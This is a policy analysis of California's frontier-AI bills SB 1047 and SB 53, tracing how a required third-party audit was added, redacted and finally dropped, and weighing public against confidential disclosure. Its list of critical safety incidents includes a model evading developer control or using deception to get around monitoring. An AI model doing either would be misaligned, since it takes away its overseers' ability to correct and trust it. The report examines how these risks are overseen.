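# California's SB 1047 and SB 53: should reports on the safety of frontier AI be public or confidential?

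## What would SB 1047 have made public about an AI audit?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are two California bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. The Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Both bills require AI companies to write down how they manage severe risks and to disclose part of what they write. They differ on how much companies must disclose, to whom, and whether an outsider must check it.

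SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. SB 1047 used the same threshold for a "covered model" but also required that the training cost over $100 million. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of that computation. Legislators were therefore writing rules for systems that did not yet exist. The harms they had in mind were on the scale of mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

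Both bills centre on a company document. SB 1047 and the drafts of SB 53 called it a safety and security protocol, meaning the developer's written rules for managing severe risks. As enacted, SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls it a frontier AI framework. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before (counting affiliates), must publish one and follow it. SB 53 also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and the "system card" or "model card" that companies already issue can serve as one. Other documents go only to the state. Developers report critical safety incidents, of which the law lists four kinds, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The state need not release these reports, because they are exempt from California's Public Records Act, which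 normally lets anyone request documents the state holds.

Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 included a third-party audit, in which an examiner from outside the company checks whether the developer obeyed the law or its own safety rules, much as an accounting firm checks a company's books. A regulator can act on a bad finding by demanding changes or going to court, but it may be short of staff or unwilling, and if the report is secret, nobody else will know there was anything to act on. A published finding reaches customers, researchers, journalists and legislators, who can put pressure on both the company and the regulator, but it also reaches competitors and people who want to steal or misuse the model. Keeping an audit confidential limits what it can contribute to public debate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a later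 bill on AI safety standards, opens with a passage from *Auditing AI* on how audits "move important questions about our lives and collective values into public dialogue".

### The audit clause

SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required every developer of a covered model to retain a third-party auditor each year, beginning on 1 January 2026. The requirement is in section 22603(e) of the enrolled text, the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor.

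The auditor would have checked whether the developer complied with the requirements of section 22603, not just whether it kept its own promises. That section required a developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, to be able to shut it down, to carry out its safety and security protocol as written, and to assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm. It also forbade release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Some provisions were plainly meant to make auditing possible. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them, and the developer had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests. The auditor was entitled to see unredacted materials to the extent the audit required them.

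At the end the auditor had to produce a report with four things in it:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer took to comply;
- any instances of noncompliance that the auditor found, with recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it had put senior people in charge of compliance and given them the power to do the job;
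- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

This list does not include an overall grade or a new measurement of how dangerous the model is. A reader would have learned whether the company followed the rules and how well it had organised itself to follow them. But one of the rules banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, so an auditor would probably have had to consider the risk itself, at least to some extent.

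The developer would then have had to "conspicuously publish" a redacted copy of the report and send that copy to the Attorney General. It could remove a passage only where this was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, or information that state or federal law makes confidential. It had to keep the full report for as long as the model was available, plus five years, and show it to the Attorney General on request. The bill exempted the full report from the Public Records Act, so a journalist could not have obtained it from the state. The California Constitution requires the Legislature to justify any such limit on access to official papers, and the Legislature's reason was that full protocols and audit reports might contain proprietary information, or information about the models "that could threaten public safety if disclosed to the public".

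SB 1047 would have made both the audit report and the safety and security protocol partly public and partly confidential. Other documents would have gone only to the Attorney General.

| Document | The public | The Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | Redacted copy | Redacted copy; full copy on request |
| Auditor's report | Redacted copy | Redacted copy; full copy on request |
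| Yearly statement of compliance | No duty to publish | The statement |
| Safety incident report | No duty to publish | The report, within 72 hours |

The bill did not require compliance statements or incident reports to be published, nor did it specifically exempt them from the Public Records Act. Requests for them would presumably have fallen under the Act's general rules.

How much the public would have learned about an audit depends on the redactions, which the developer, not the auditor, would have chosen. The bill did not allow redactions to avoid embarrassment, so a company could not lawfully have removed a finding of noncompliance just because it looked bad. But if an auditor had found that a developer did too little to protect its model from theft, the company could have made a reasonable public-safety case for removing that finding, even though the public would want to know about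 it.

SB 1047 also would not have required developers to say what kind of information they had redacted or why, so a reader could not have told whether a redaction hid a trade secret or a safety failure. The drafters of SB 53 evidently saw this as a fault. The July 2025 draft of that bill required developers to describe "the character and justification of the redaction", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

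The Attorney General could have checked the redactions by requesting the full report. This check was limited, because the Attorney General would not have received the full report automatically and would have had to decide from the redacted copy whether to ask for it. The remedies for excessive redaction were also limited. The bill's large civil penalties for developers, up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, applied only where a violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For an over-redacted report, the likely remedy was a court order to publish a fuller one.

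### Faults in the drafting

SB 1047 would have required audits from 1 January 2026, but it gave the Government Operations Agency, a state department, until 1 January 2027 to issue binding auditing requirements "to ensure the integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness of the auditing process". The agency could have moved faster, but its rules needed the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models, whose members were to take their seats only from 1 January 2026. Until the rules were issued, an auditor had to be independent and follow "best practices for auditors", and the bill defined neither requirement. That might have been enough for an established profession, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described AI auditing as a "nascent industry" in the summer of 2025. A developer choosing and paying its own auditor in 2026 would have had wide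 latitude over the kind of audit it received, and the first published reports might not have been comparable.

The penalty clause for auditors has a different problem, which looks like a numbering error. Section 22606(a)(3) would have made an auditor liable for any violation of paragraph (6) of the audit clause, whatever the auditor's state of mind, but for violations of the other paragraphs only if the auditor acted intentionally or with reckless disregard. Paragraph (6), however, requires the developer to publish the report. The drafters almost certainly meant paragraph (7), which binds auditors and forbids them to knowingly make a material misrepresentation. The error would have had little practical effect, because an auditor who knowingly misrepresents something has acted intentionally and would have been liable anyway.

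The nearby text has other drafting errors. The $50,000 limit on the penalty for a first violation refers only to the section on operators of large computing clusters, so it is unclear what penalty an auditor would have faced for a first violation, apart from the $10 million ceiling for related violations. The audit clause also cites the wrong subdivision for the agency's rules, the one on computing thresholds. A court would probably have overlooked most of these errors, but they suggest that the clause was finished in a hurry, and the bill's history supports this.

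### How the audit entered the bill

SB 1047, as Wiener introduced it in February 2024, did not require an outside audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the version of 20 March, lists "conducting audits, as appropriate" as the developer's only auditing duty. A proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited third parties to certify that developers followed best practices, but developers did not have to use them. As the committee described it, the bill would not have made any audit report public.

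The Assembly added the compulsory audit after the Senate passed the bill on 21 May. On 18 June, its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that, from 1 January 2028, no developer could use or release a covered model until an accredited auditor had certified that the developer complied with the law.

The certificate requirement lasted about two weeks. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill with further amendments on 2 July, by 9 votes to 1 according to FastDemocracy, and the text the California Legislature printed the next day no longer included the certificate. It instead required a yearly audit, still starting in 2028, and a report with the same four contents as in the final bill. The audit would examine a company's conduct without holding up a release. The developer would send the report to the Frontier Model Division with its annual certification, and the division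 would publish "summarized findings" based on developers' submissions. Under this version, the public would have read the division's summary but not the auditor's report.

Amendments in August replaced the audit summary with a published, redacted report, gave the Attorney General a right to the full report and added an exemption from the Public Records Act. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments on 15 August, and the California Legislature lists amended versions from 19 and 22 August. Tech Policy Press reported that the committee's amendments also scrapped the Frontier Model Division and replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. The first audits were moved up from 2028 to 2026, so they would have come before the rules governing them.

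The timing suggests that publication was added to the bill partly because removing the division left no state office to read and summarise the reports. A summary by officials who had read everything might have been bland, but the company under audit would not have edited it. The published report would have contained the auditor's own words, minus the company's redactions. Whether the public would have gained from the change depends on how heavily developers would have redacted the reports, which is unknown because no developer ever had to publish one under the bill.

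### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations on record against it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents and described Anthropic as cautiously in favour. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on model size. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed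 them. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" that could keep pace with the technology, and he pointed to risk analyses that federal and state agencies were already doing.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and disagreed with those who saw no role for the state.

Newsom's veto message does not mention audits, auditors, redactions, the publication of reports or the Attorney General's access to them. The word "transparency" occurs once, in a list of principles behind other AI bills and his administration's actions. When Newsom summarised SB 1047, he mentioned its safeguards and the new Board of Frontier Models but not the audit.

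The published audits failed because they were part of a bill that Newsom rejected for other reasons, so the veto should not be read as a judgment on them. His phrase "false sense of security" could be stretched to cover a clean audit report that reassures people too much, but he did not make that argument. His demand for evidence could equally support yearly audits, which would have produced some evidence. After the veto, he commissioned experts to study frontier AI policy, and their findings became the Working Group report of June 2025. He did not indicate to the Legislature whether a second bill should keep the audit.

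## How did the audit disappear from SB 53, and what does the law disclose instead?

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) on 17 June 2025. The group took no position on any particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". It reasoned that developers know more than anyone else about their own models, so policy should start from what developers disclose and then let others check it.

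### The case for outside checks

Companies can disclose only what they know, and Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers alone do not understand the risks of such a new technology well enough. Outside assessors number in the thousands, have more varied backgrounds and have no commercial ties to the developer. The Working Group also expected companies to compete on safety if their safety measures were public and verified, because a company that fell behind would stand out.

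The Working Group leaned towards publishing the results. Journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and governments have few staff to look for it. But the Working Group accepted that some information should go only to a government agency or a certified auditor. It also thought companies could give the government commercially sensitive material at little risk if the government kept it secure.

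This is weaker support for an audit like SB 1047's than it first appears. Bommasani and colleagues' discussion of third-party assessment was mostly about researchers who probe models for dangerous behaviour, and whom companies can currently ban for doing so. They proposed legal protection for those researchers and better channels for reporting flaws, not a yearly compliance audit. They also distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", whom the developer hires. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays is arguably closer to a contractor. Still, the Working Group endorsed "third-party auditing" by name when it drew lessons from the history of the tobacco and energy industries.

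The Working Group's report also contains a much-cited warning that AI auditing is immature, but that warning came from members of the public. More than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft in March 2025, and some pointed to an "immature third-party evaluation ecosystem", a lack of standards, and evaluators' difficulty getting access to models. The Working Group passed these comments on and noted that it disagreed with many of the critiques it had received, without specifying which. The Working Group itself wrote only that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, which is a serious problem for anyone measuring how dangerous a model is but matters less for an auditor checking whether a company ran the tests it promised.

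### The July drafts

By then the Senate had already passed SB 53, by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress. Wiener amended the bill on 8 July to put the Working Group's recommendations into law.

The 8 July version did not require an audit. The Working Group had listed whistleblower protections, "third-party evaluations" and public information sharing as the key instruments of transparency. The bill's opening findings repeated that sentence but left out the evaluations.

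In other ways, this draft would have required developers to disclose more to the public than the final law does. Under the version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 16 July, developers would have had to publish the results of risk assessments with each new model. If an outside firm had tested the model, the developer would have had to disclose how much access the firm had, whether it was independent, and any limits the developer had placed on what the firm could tell the public or officials. Developers would also have had to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning a company's own use of a model, often before its release. The committee thought this especially important because the most serious risks might emerge well before a model reaches customers.

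The committee noticed that SB 53 had no audit requirement. New York's legislature had just passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, that did require audits, and the committee called this "arguably the most significant difference" between the two bills. With Wiener's agreement, it added a requirement for yearly audits starting on 1 January 2030. It argued that the public should not rely on developers to assess themselves, just as a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. The committee delayed the requirement because the auditing industry was immature. If the law guaranteed demand for audits from 2030, auditing firms would have about four years to prepare.

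Under the July draft, the auditor would have reported whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety and security protocol, and identified any part of the protocol too vague to judge compliance. Identifying vague parts would have made it harder for a developer to pass by promising nothing definite. The audit was narrower than SB 1047's, which covered the developer's legal duties as well as its own rules. But the July draft was stricter about who could do the work, requiring the auditor's team to include expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of AI models.

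Almost all of the results would have been confidential. The developer would have kept the full report for five years. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary", exempt from the Public Records Act. The Attorney General could have shared the summary with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and state agencies. The public would have received only a yearly report of "anonymized and aggregated information", which might have shown, for example, how many developers had broken their own rules without naming them.

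SB 1047 would have required developers to post a redacted audit report on their websites and to give the Attorney General the full report on demand. The July draft of SB 53 required neither. The committee argued at length for audits but only briefly for keeping the summaries confidential, saying they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a security flaw, but a weak one for withholding the fact that a company skipped a step. The committee also quoted the Working Group's prediction that public, verified disclosure would make companies compete on safety, yet its amendments would have kept customers and investors from knowing which companies had passed their audits.

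### The September amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with amendments on 29 August, and the Assembly amended it on 2 and 5 September. The 5 September version contained no audit requirement. *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dated 11 September, lists the removal of the audit first among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

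The committee listed the organisations that opposed the bill, but it did not say which of them had objected to the audit, or why. The immaturity of the auditing industry cannot easily explain the audit's removal, since the committee had already postponed the first audit to 2030 for that reason. Wiener later told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but withheld any direct communication with Wiener or his staff.

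Several other changes reduced what the public would see. Developers would send confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to Cal OES instead of publishing the assessments on their websites. They no longer had to disclose how much access outside testers had and under what restrictions, or explain why they had decided to release a model. The revenue threshold for the strictest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.

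The July drafts required a developer to "implement" its protocol. The September text clarified this duty by adding "comply with" and made failure to comply a specific ground for a penalty. A developer that breaks its own published rules therefore clearly breaks the law, but the law assigns no outside examiner to check for violations.

The Assembly passed this version on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8.

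### What developers publish and what they send in confidence

Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers publish two kinds of document:

- **Frontier AI frameworks.** Large frontier developers describe, among other things, how they decide that a model is dangerous, how they reduce the risk, how they protect the model from theft and how they use third parties to assess their work. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.
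- **Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer publishes basic facts about a new or substantially modified frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses. Large frontier developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved.

A large developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

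Two other kinds of document go to Cal OES in confidence:

- **Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.
- **Internal-use summaries.** Large frontier developers summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They do this every three months by default, but they can set another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing.

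Incident reports and internal-use summaries are both exempt from the Public Records Act. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, but SB 53 requires no such report on the internal-use summaries.

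The definition of an incident depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The four kinds of critical safety incident are:

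1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

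Only the fourth type of incident can occur before anyone is harmed. The July drafts covered any theft of model weights, but under the enacted law, if a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft to Cal OES unless someone was hurt.

### Redactions, penalties and whistleblowers

A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The 8 July draft already allowed trade-secret redactions, although the San Francisco Public Press listed them among the late concessions.

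However, SB 53 gives the Attorney General no express right to see the unredacted documents, whereas SB 1047 would have given that right for both the protocol and the audit report. The Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers, or sue and seek the documents through the court. Under the five-year rule, the documents should at least still exist.

The Attorney General is also the only official who can sue for a civil penalty under the Act, yet the confidential reports go to Cal OES. Cal OES may share incident reports with other state agencies, but the Act has no such provision for internal-use summaries and requires Cal OES to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. If a summary is late or inadequate, the Attorney General may not find out unless Cal OES reports it.

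The final law sets penalties by severity, up to $1 million per violation. The July committee draft set them from $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody to $10 million for a repeated, knowing violation that put lives at risk. The final law is more lenient on the worst conduct but allows a larger penalty for minor failures. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

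Enforcement also needs staff. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected to need eight people and about $2 million a year, and could not do the work without new money. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, a task the final text assigns to Cal OES, so it was probably based on an earlier draft.

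Without an audit, the state depends more on insiders to report violations, but the September amendments also reduced protection for those insiders. The July committee draft protected contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. It also barred developers from using contracts to stop an outside safety firm from going to the Attorney General. The final law's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out, this excludes auditors and red-teamers, the specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

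The remaining whistleblower protection also applies when a covered employee reports a violation of the Act that has hurt nobody. This makes it somewhat broader than the San Francisco Public Press suggested when it reported that employees generally qualify only after harm has occurred. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of state law.

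### A skipped test under three texts

Suppose a large developer promises in its protocol to test, before every release, whether the new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its staff fall behind schedule and the company releases the model without the test, but nobody is hurt.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53, July committee draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would learn of it through required reports? | The public and the Attorney General | The Attorney General | Possibly nobody |
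| When? | After the next yearly audit | Within 30 days of the end of a yearly audit, from 2030 | No set time |
| In what detail? | The auditor's finding, minus redactions; the full report to the Attorney General on request | A high-level summary; the public might see an anonymous statistic | Whatever a reader can infer from the published documents |

Under SB 1047, a model could have been in use for most of a year before the auditor arrived. But the auditor would have had to report any noncompliance, and the company would have struggled to justify redacting the fact that it had skipped a test, even if it could redact the test's details.

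Under the July draft, audits would not have begun until 2030, and the auditor would have had to report only "substantial" noncompliance. A missed biological-weapons test should have qualified, though a company might have argued that one omission in a year of testing was not substantial. The summary had to present the outcome fairly "in all material respects", which might have required a sentence on the missing test or only a statement that the developer had not fully complied.

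By skipping the test, the company has violated its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million under the enacted law. But the skipped test is not a critical safety incident, so the company does not have to report it to Cal OES. The transparency report must summarise the assessments the company carried out, but the Act does not specifically require it to list those it missed. A reader could compare the report with the framework and notice that the test was missing, provided the framework described the test clearly and the company had not redacted that passage. Falsely claiming to have run the test would be a separate violation, but harder for an outsider to detect.

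An employee could also tell the Attorney General. That report would be exempt from the Public Records Act, so the public might hear nothing unless the Attorney General sued or someone spoke to the press.

If the company used the model only internally, outsiders would have even less information. Under both July drafts, they could have looked for the missing test in the internal-use assessments on the company's website, but under the enacted law, only Cal OES receives a summary of them.

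## Who argued for publication, and who for confidentiality?

Companies, trade associations and campaigners wrote at length about what AI developers should publish, but said almost nothing in public about whether an auditor's report should be published. This is partly because the letters on SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in its analyses of 16 July and 11 September 2025 responded to drafts that did not require an audit. The July letters addressed a draft from before the requirement was added, and the September letters addressed one from after it was removed. Anyone who objected to the audit while it was in the bill must have done so in other letters or in private.

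### The AI companies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote about both bills. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it heavily. Anthropic asked them to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division and have developers publish a redacted safety and security protocol instead of filing one with the division. Each company would decide what its protocol contained. Before any harm occurred, the state would act mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol, or lied about it. If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the company would share legal liability. The letter does not mention audits, which the bill already required.

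SB 53 as enacted closely resembles this proposal. Anthropic also wanted 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, a five-year duty to keep the protocol, and whistleblower rules limited to direct employees, and SB 53 has versions of all three. The main difference is liability: *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, states that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. California therefore adopted the transparency Anthropic had proposed in 2024 but not the deterrent meant to support it.

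By 21 August 2024, legislators had accepted many of Anthropic's requests, and Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. In this second letter, Anthropic worried that the state's binding rules for auditors and the bill's vague duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid harm might together bring back some of the prescriptive enforcement that the amendments had removed. It also worried that badly run audits might neglect the core safety questions. But it thought a well-run system could produce clear standards, and it named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

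In the same letter, Anthropic complained that the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence" to companies' safety plans. It neither asked for nor opposed an obvious remedy, a published audit report. It wrote that many mechanisms could create transparency and that the end result was what mattered.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed a law requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks and system cards, so that companies could not later withdraw disclosures they were making voluntarily. Developers would certify their own adherence to their frameworks, according to thehorseman's newsletter summary, *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models*. The Assembly committee compared similar self-assessment to students grading their own exams.

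Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for using disclosure requirements instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It did not say whether it counted audits among those mandates. The audit in the July draft would hardly have been one, since it checked a company only against the company's own rules. In its support letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in September, Anthropic did not mention audits either, but it argued for compulsory publication because companies might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. In a later, undated policy proposal, Anthropic went further and recommended that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, whereas SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model.

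OpenAI mostly argued about whether the state or federal government should regulate AI. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, arguing that risks such as biological weapons were matters of national security, which federal agencies were better equipped to handle. It did not discuss audits, redactions or publication in the letter. Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

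A year later, OpenAI made a request that would have directly affected publication. On 11 August, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. In the letter, as quoted in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Lehane asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the European code, PYMNTS reported.

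The European code requires companies to write safety frameworks and model cards but not to publish them in full, according to Transformer. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that companies make their European disclosures privately to a government agency, while SB 53's disclosures are "more high level" but public. OpenAI's request would therefore have let a company comply in California while publishing less than SB 53 otherwise required. It would presumably also have excused the company from the 2030 audit, which was still in the bill.

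OpenAI (2025) defended the request by warning that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. It did not present the request as a way to keep information secret. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whom Transformer quoted, suspected that OpenAI really just wanted fewer bills. The Legislature gave OpenAI only a small part of what it wanted. Cal OES may recognise federal rules that are at least as strict as SB 53's. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this might lead to a national standard for incident reporting, but its analysis mentions no such option for European rules.

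OpenAI changed its position in 2026. In August, after its own security incidents, it asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* described the company's new approach, "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become a national standard. On 9 September, according to Nair (2026), OpenAI endorsed SB 813, on independent risk assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. If Nair's account is right, OpenAI now supports some form of outside assessment, but that does not commit it to publishing the results.

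### The trade associations

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in July 2025, it argued that detailed transparency reports would help competitors and show malicious actors where a model's safeguards were weak. It did not think redactions solved the problem, because the bill required companies to describe and justify them, and even that could reveal business strategy or vulnerabilities. It also objected that publication raised "legal and reputational risks" over speculative harms. Supporters of publication would reply that reputational risk gives companies a reason to be careful.

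The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In July, the chamber's coalition compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank putting its camera locations and guards' routines online. It also worried that a published protocol would tie a company to one safeguard after a better one became available. The coalition wanted companies to be able to redact any "confidential or proprietary information", a much wider category than trade secrets. Anthropic's proposal that month also allowed redaction of confidential business information, according to thehorseman.

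In September, the three associations also objected to the confidential internal-use summaries that had replaced published assessments. They called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that, without "ironclad safeguards", cybercriminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of them. The associations wanted developers to disclose less to the state as well as to the public.

The associations' letters, as the committee printed them, do not mention audits. No one mentioned them at the committee's hearing on 11 September either, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener listed the main amendments but not the removal of the audit, and the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added the audit in July, did not bring it up. Wiener said he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration", and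 a witness for one of the bill's sponsors also described negotiations with the Governor's administration. So the administration helped to shape the package that removed the audit, though neither speaker said who had asked for that change.

### The bill's supporters

Wiener defended a mixture of publication and confidentiality. At the hearing he told legislators that companies could redact trade secrets and report on internal models confidentially, and noted that those models had not yet been publicly deployed. That is a reason to keep the reports from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep the risks from the public, since serious risks can emerge before deployment.

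Three organisations sponsored SB 53:

- Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, argued that many companies had already promised basic safety testing and transparency, and that SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to those promises.
- The Secure AI Project, writing with allied groups in July, objected that companies were managing severe risks "without any requirement that they inform the public". It wanted them to publish their protocols and the results of their risk assessments.
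- Economic Security California Action used its testimony to support CalCompute, the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, and said little about disclosure.

The Secure AI Project's letter cited the Working Group's principle of "trust but verify", but the four recommendations it said the bill carried out did not include outside audits. None of the sponsors asked for the audit to be restored at the September hearing. They may have preferred a bill without an audit to a second veto, though they did not say so.

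The Assembly committee was the strongest public advocate of audits, but even it proposed keeping the results confidential. Some of its other arguments favor publication. It wanted developers to publish the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, so that outside experts could test the model against them and check the company's claims. It also worried that if only the Attorney General saw incident reports, other decision-makers who could respond might overlook serious risks. Audit findings that only the Attorney General can read have the same drawback.

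### Trade secrets and redactions

The Chamber of Progress had a reasonable concern that describing redactions could reveal information to a company's rivals. If a company writes that it has removed two paragraphs on a new method for detecting dangerous requests, its rivals learn that the method exists. But the draft the association was criticising required a description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a company could write only "testing method, trade secret".

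In September, the other three associations proposed that developers should not have to disclose such information at all. Developers would then have no redactions to justify, and readers could not tell whether a company was protecting a method or had none.

It is also hard to argue that safety protocols are full of trade secrets when several leading companies had published theirs voluntarily. The trade-secret argument is stronger for audit reports, because an auditor sees records that the company never chose to release. Still, an audit's main finding would be whether the company followed its own published rules, and that would rarely be a trade secret.

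### Help for attackers

In both letters, the associations quoted the same passage from the Working Group report. According to the passage, general details about a model's risks can be public, but "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities" call for care and should go first to those who can fix them. This advice supports the bank comparison, and the Legislature acted on it. The July drafts required developers to describe their practices "in specific detail", while the September text requires them to describe only how they "approach" those practices. The associations welcomed the change.

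The passage is much weaker support for the September objection to confidential reports. It concerns disclosure to the public, whereas the summaries were confidential. It also recommends only a delay, with broader disclosure after the people who can fix a flaw have had notice.

Auditors could follow the same rule. They could report immediately that a company had skipped a promised security review, but describe the resulting flaw only after the company had repaired it. Attackers could still learn where to look from the news of the skipped review, but a short delay would remove most of that risk.

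The worry about Cal OES's files is also reasonable, because an office that holds summaries from every large developer is a more attractive target than one that holds a single company's. But Cal OES must restrict access to the files, and they contain only summaries. The developers keep the full assessments and the models. A leak could still do harm, though probably less than a theft from a developer.

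### The immature auditing industry

The committee responded to concerns that the auditing field was immature by delaying the audits until 2030. Anthropic had objected more specifically in 2024 that auditors would have to judge "reasonable care" in a field without established best practices. The July 2025 version of the audit requirement did not ask auditors to make that judgment. The delay and the narrower scope answered most of the objection.

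Four years might still not have been long enough, and an auditor with only a handful of possible clients has a reason to please them. Transformer noted that the $500 million threshold exempted all but the largest developers, such as Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

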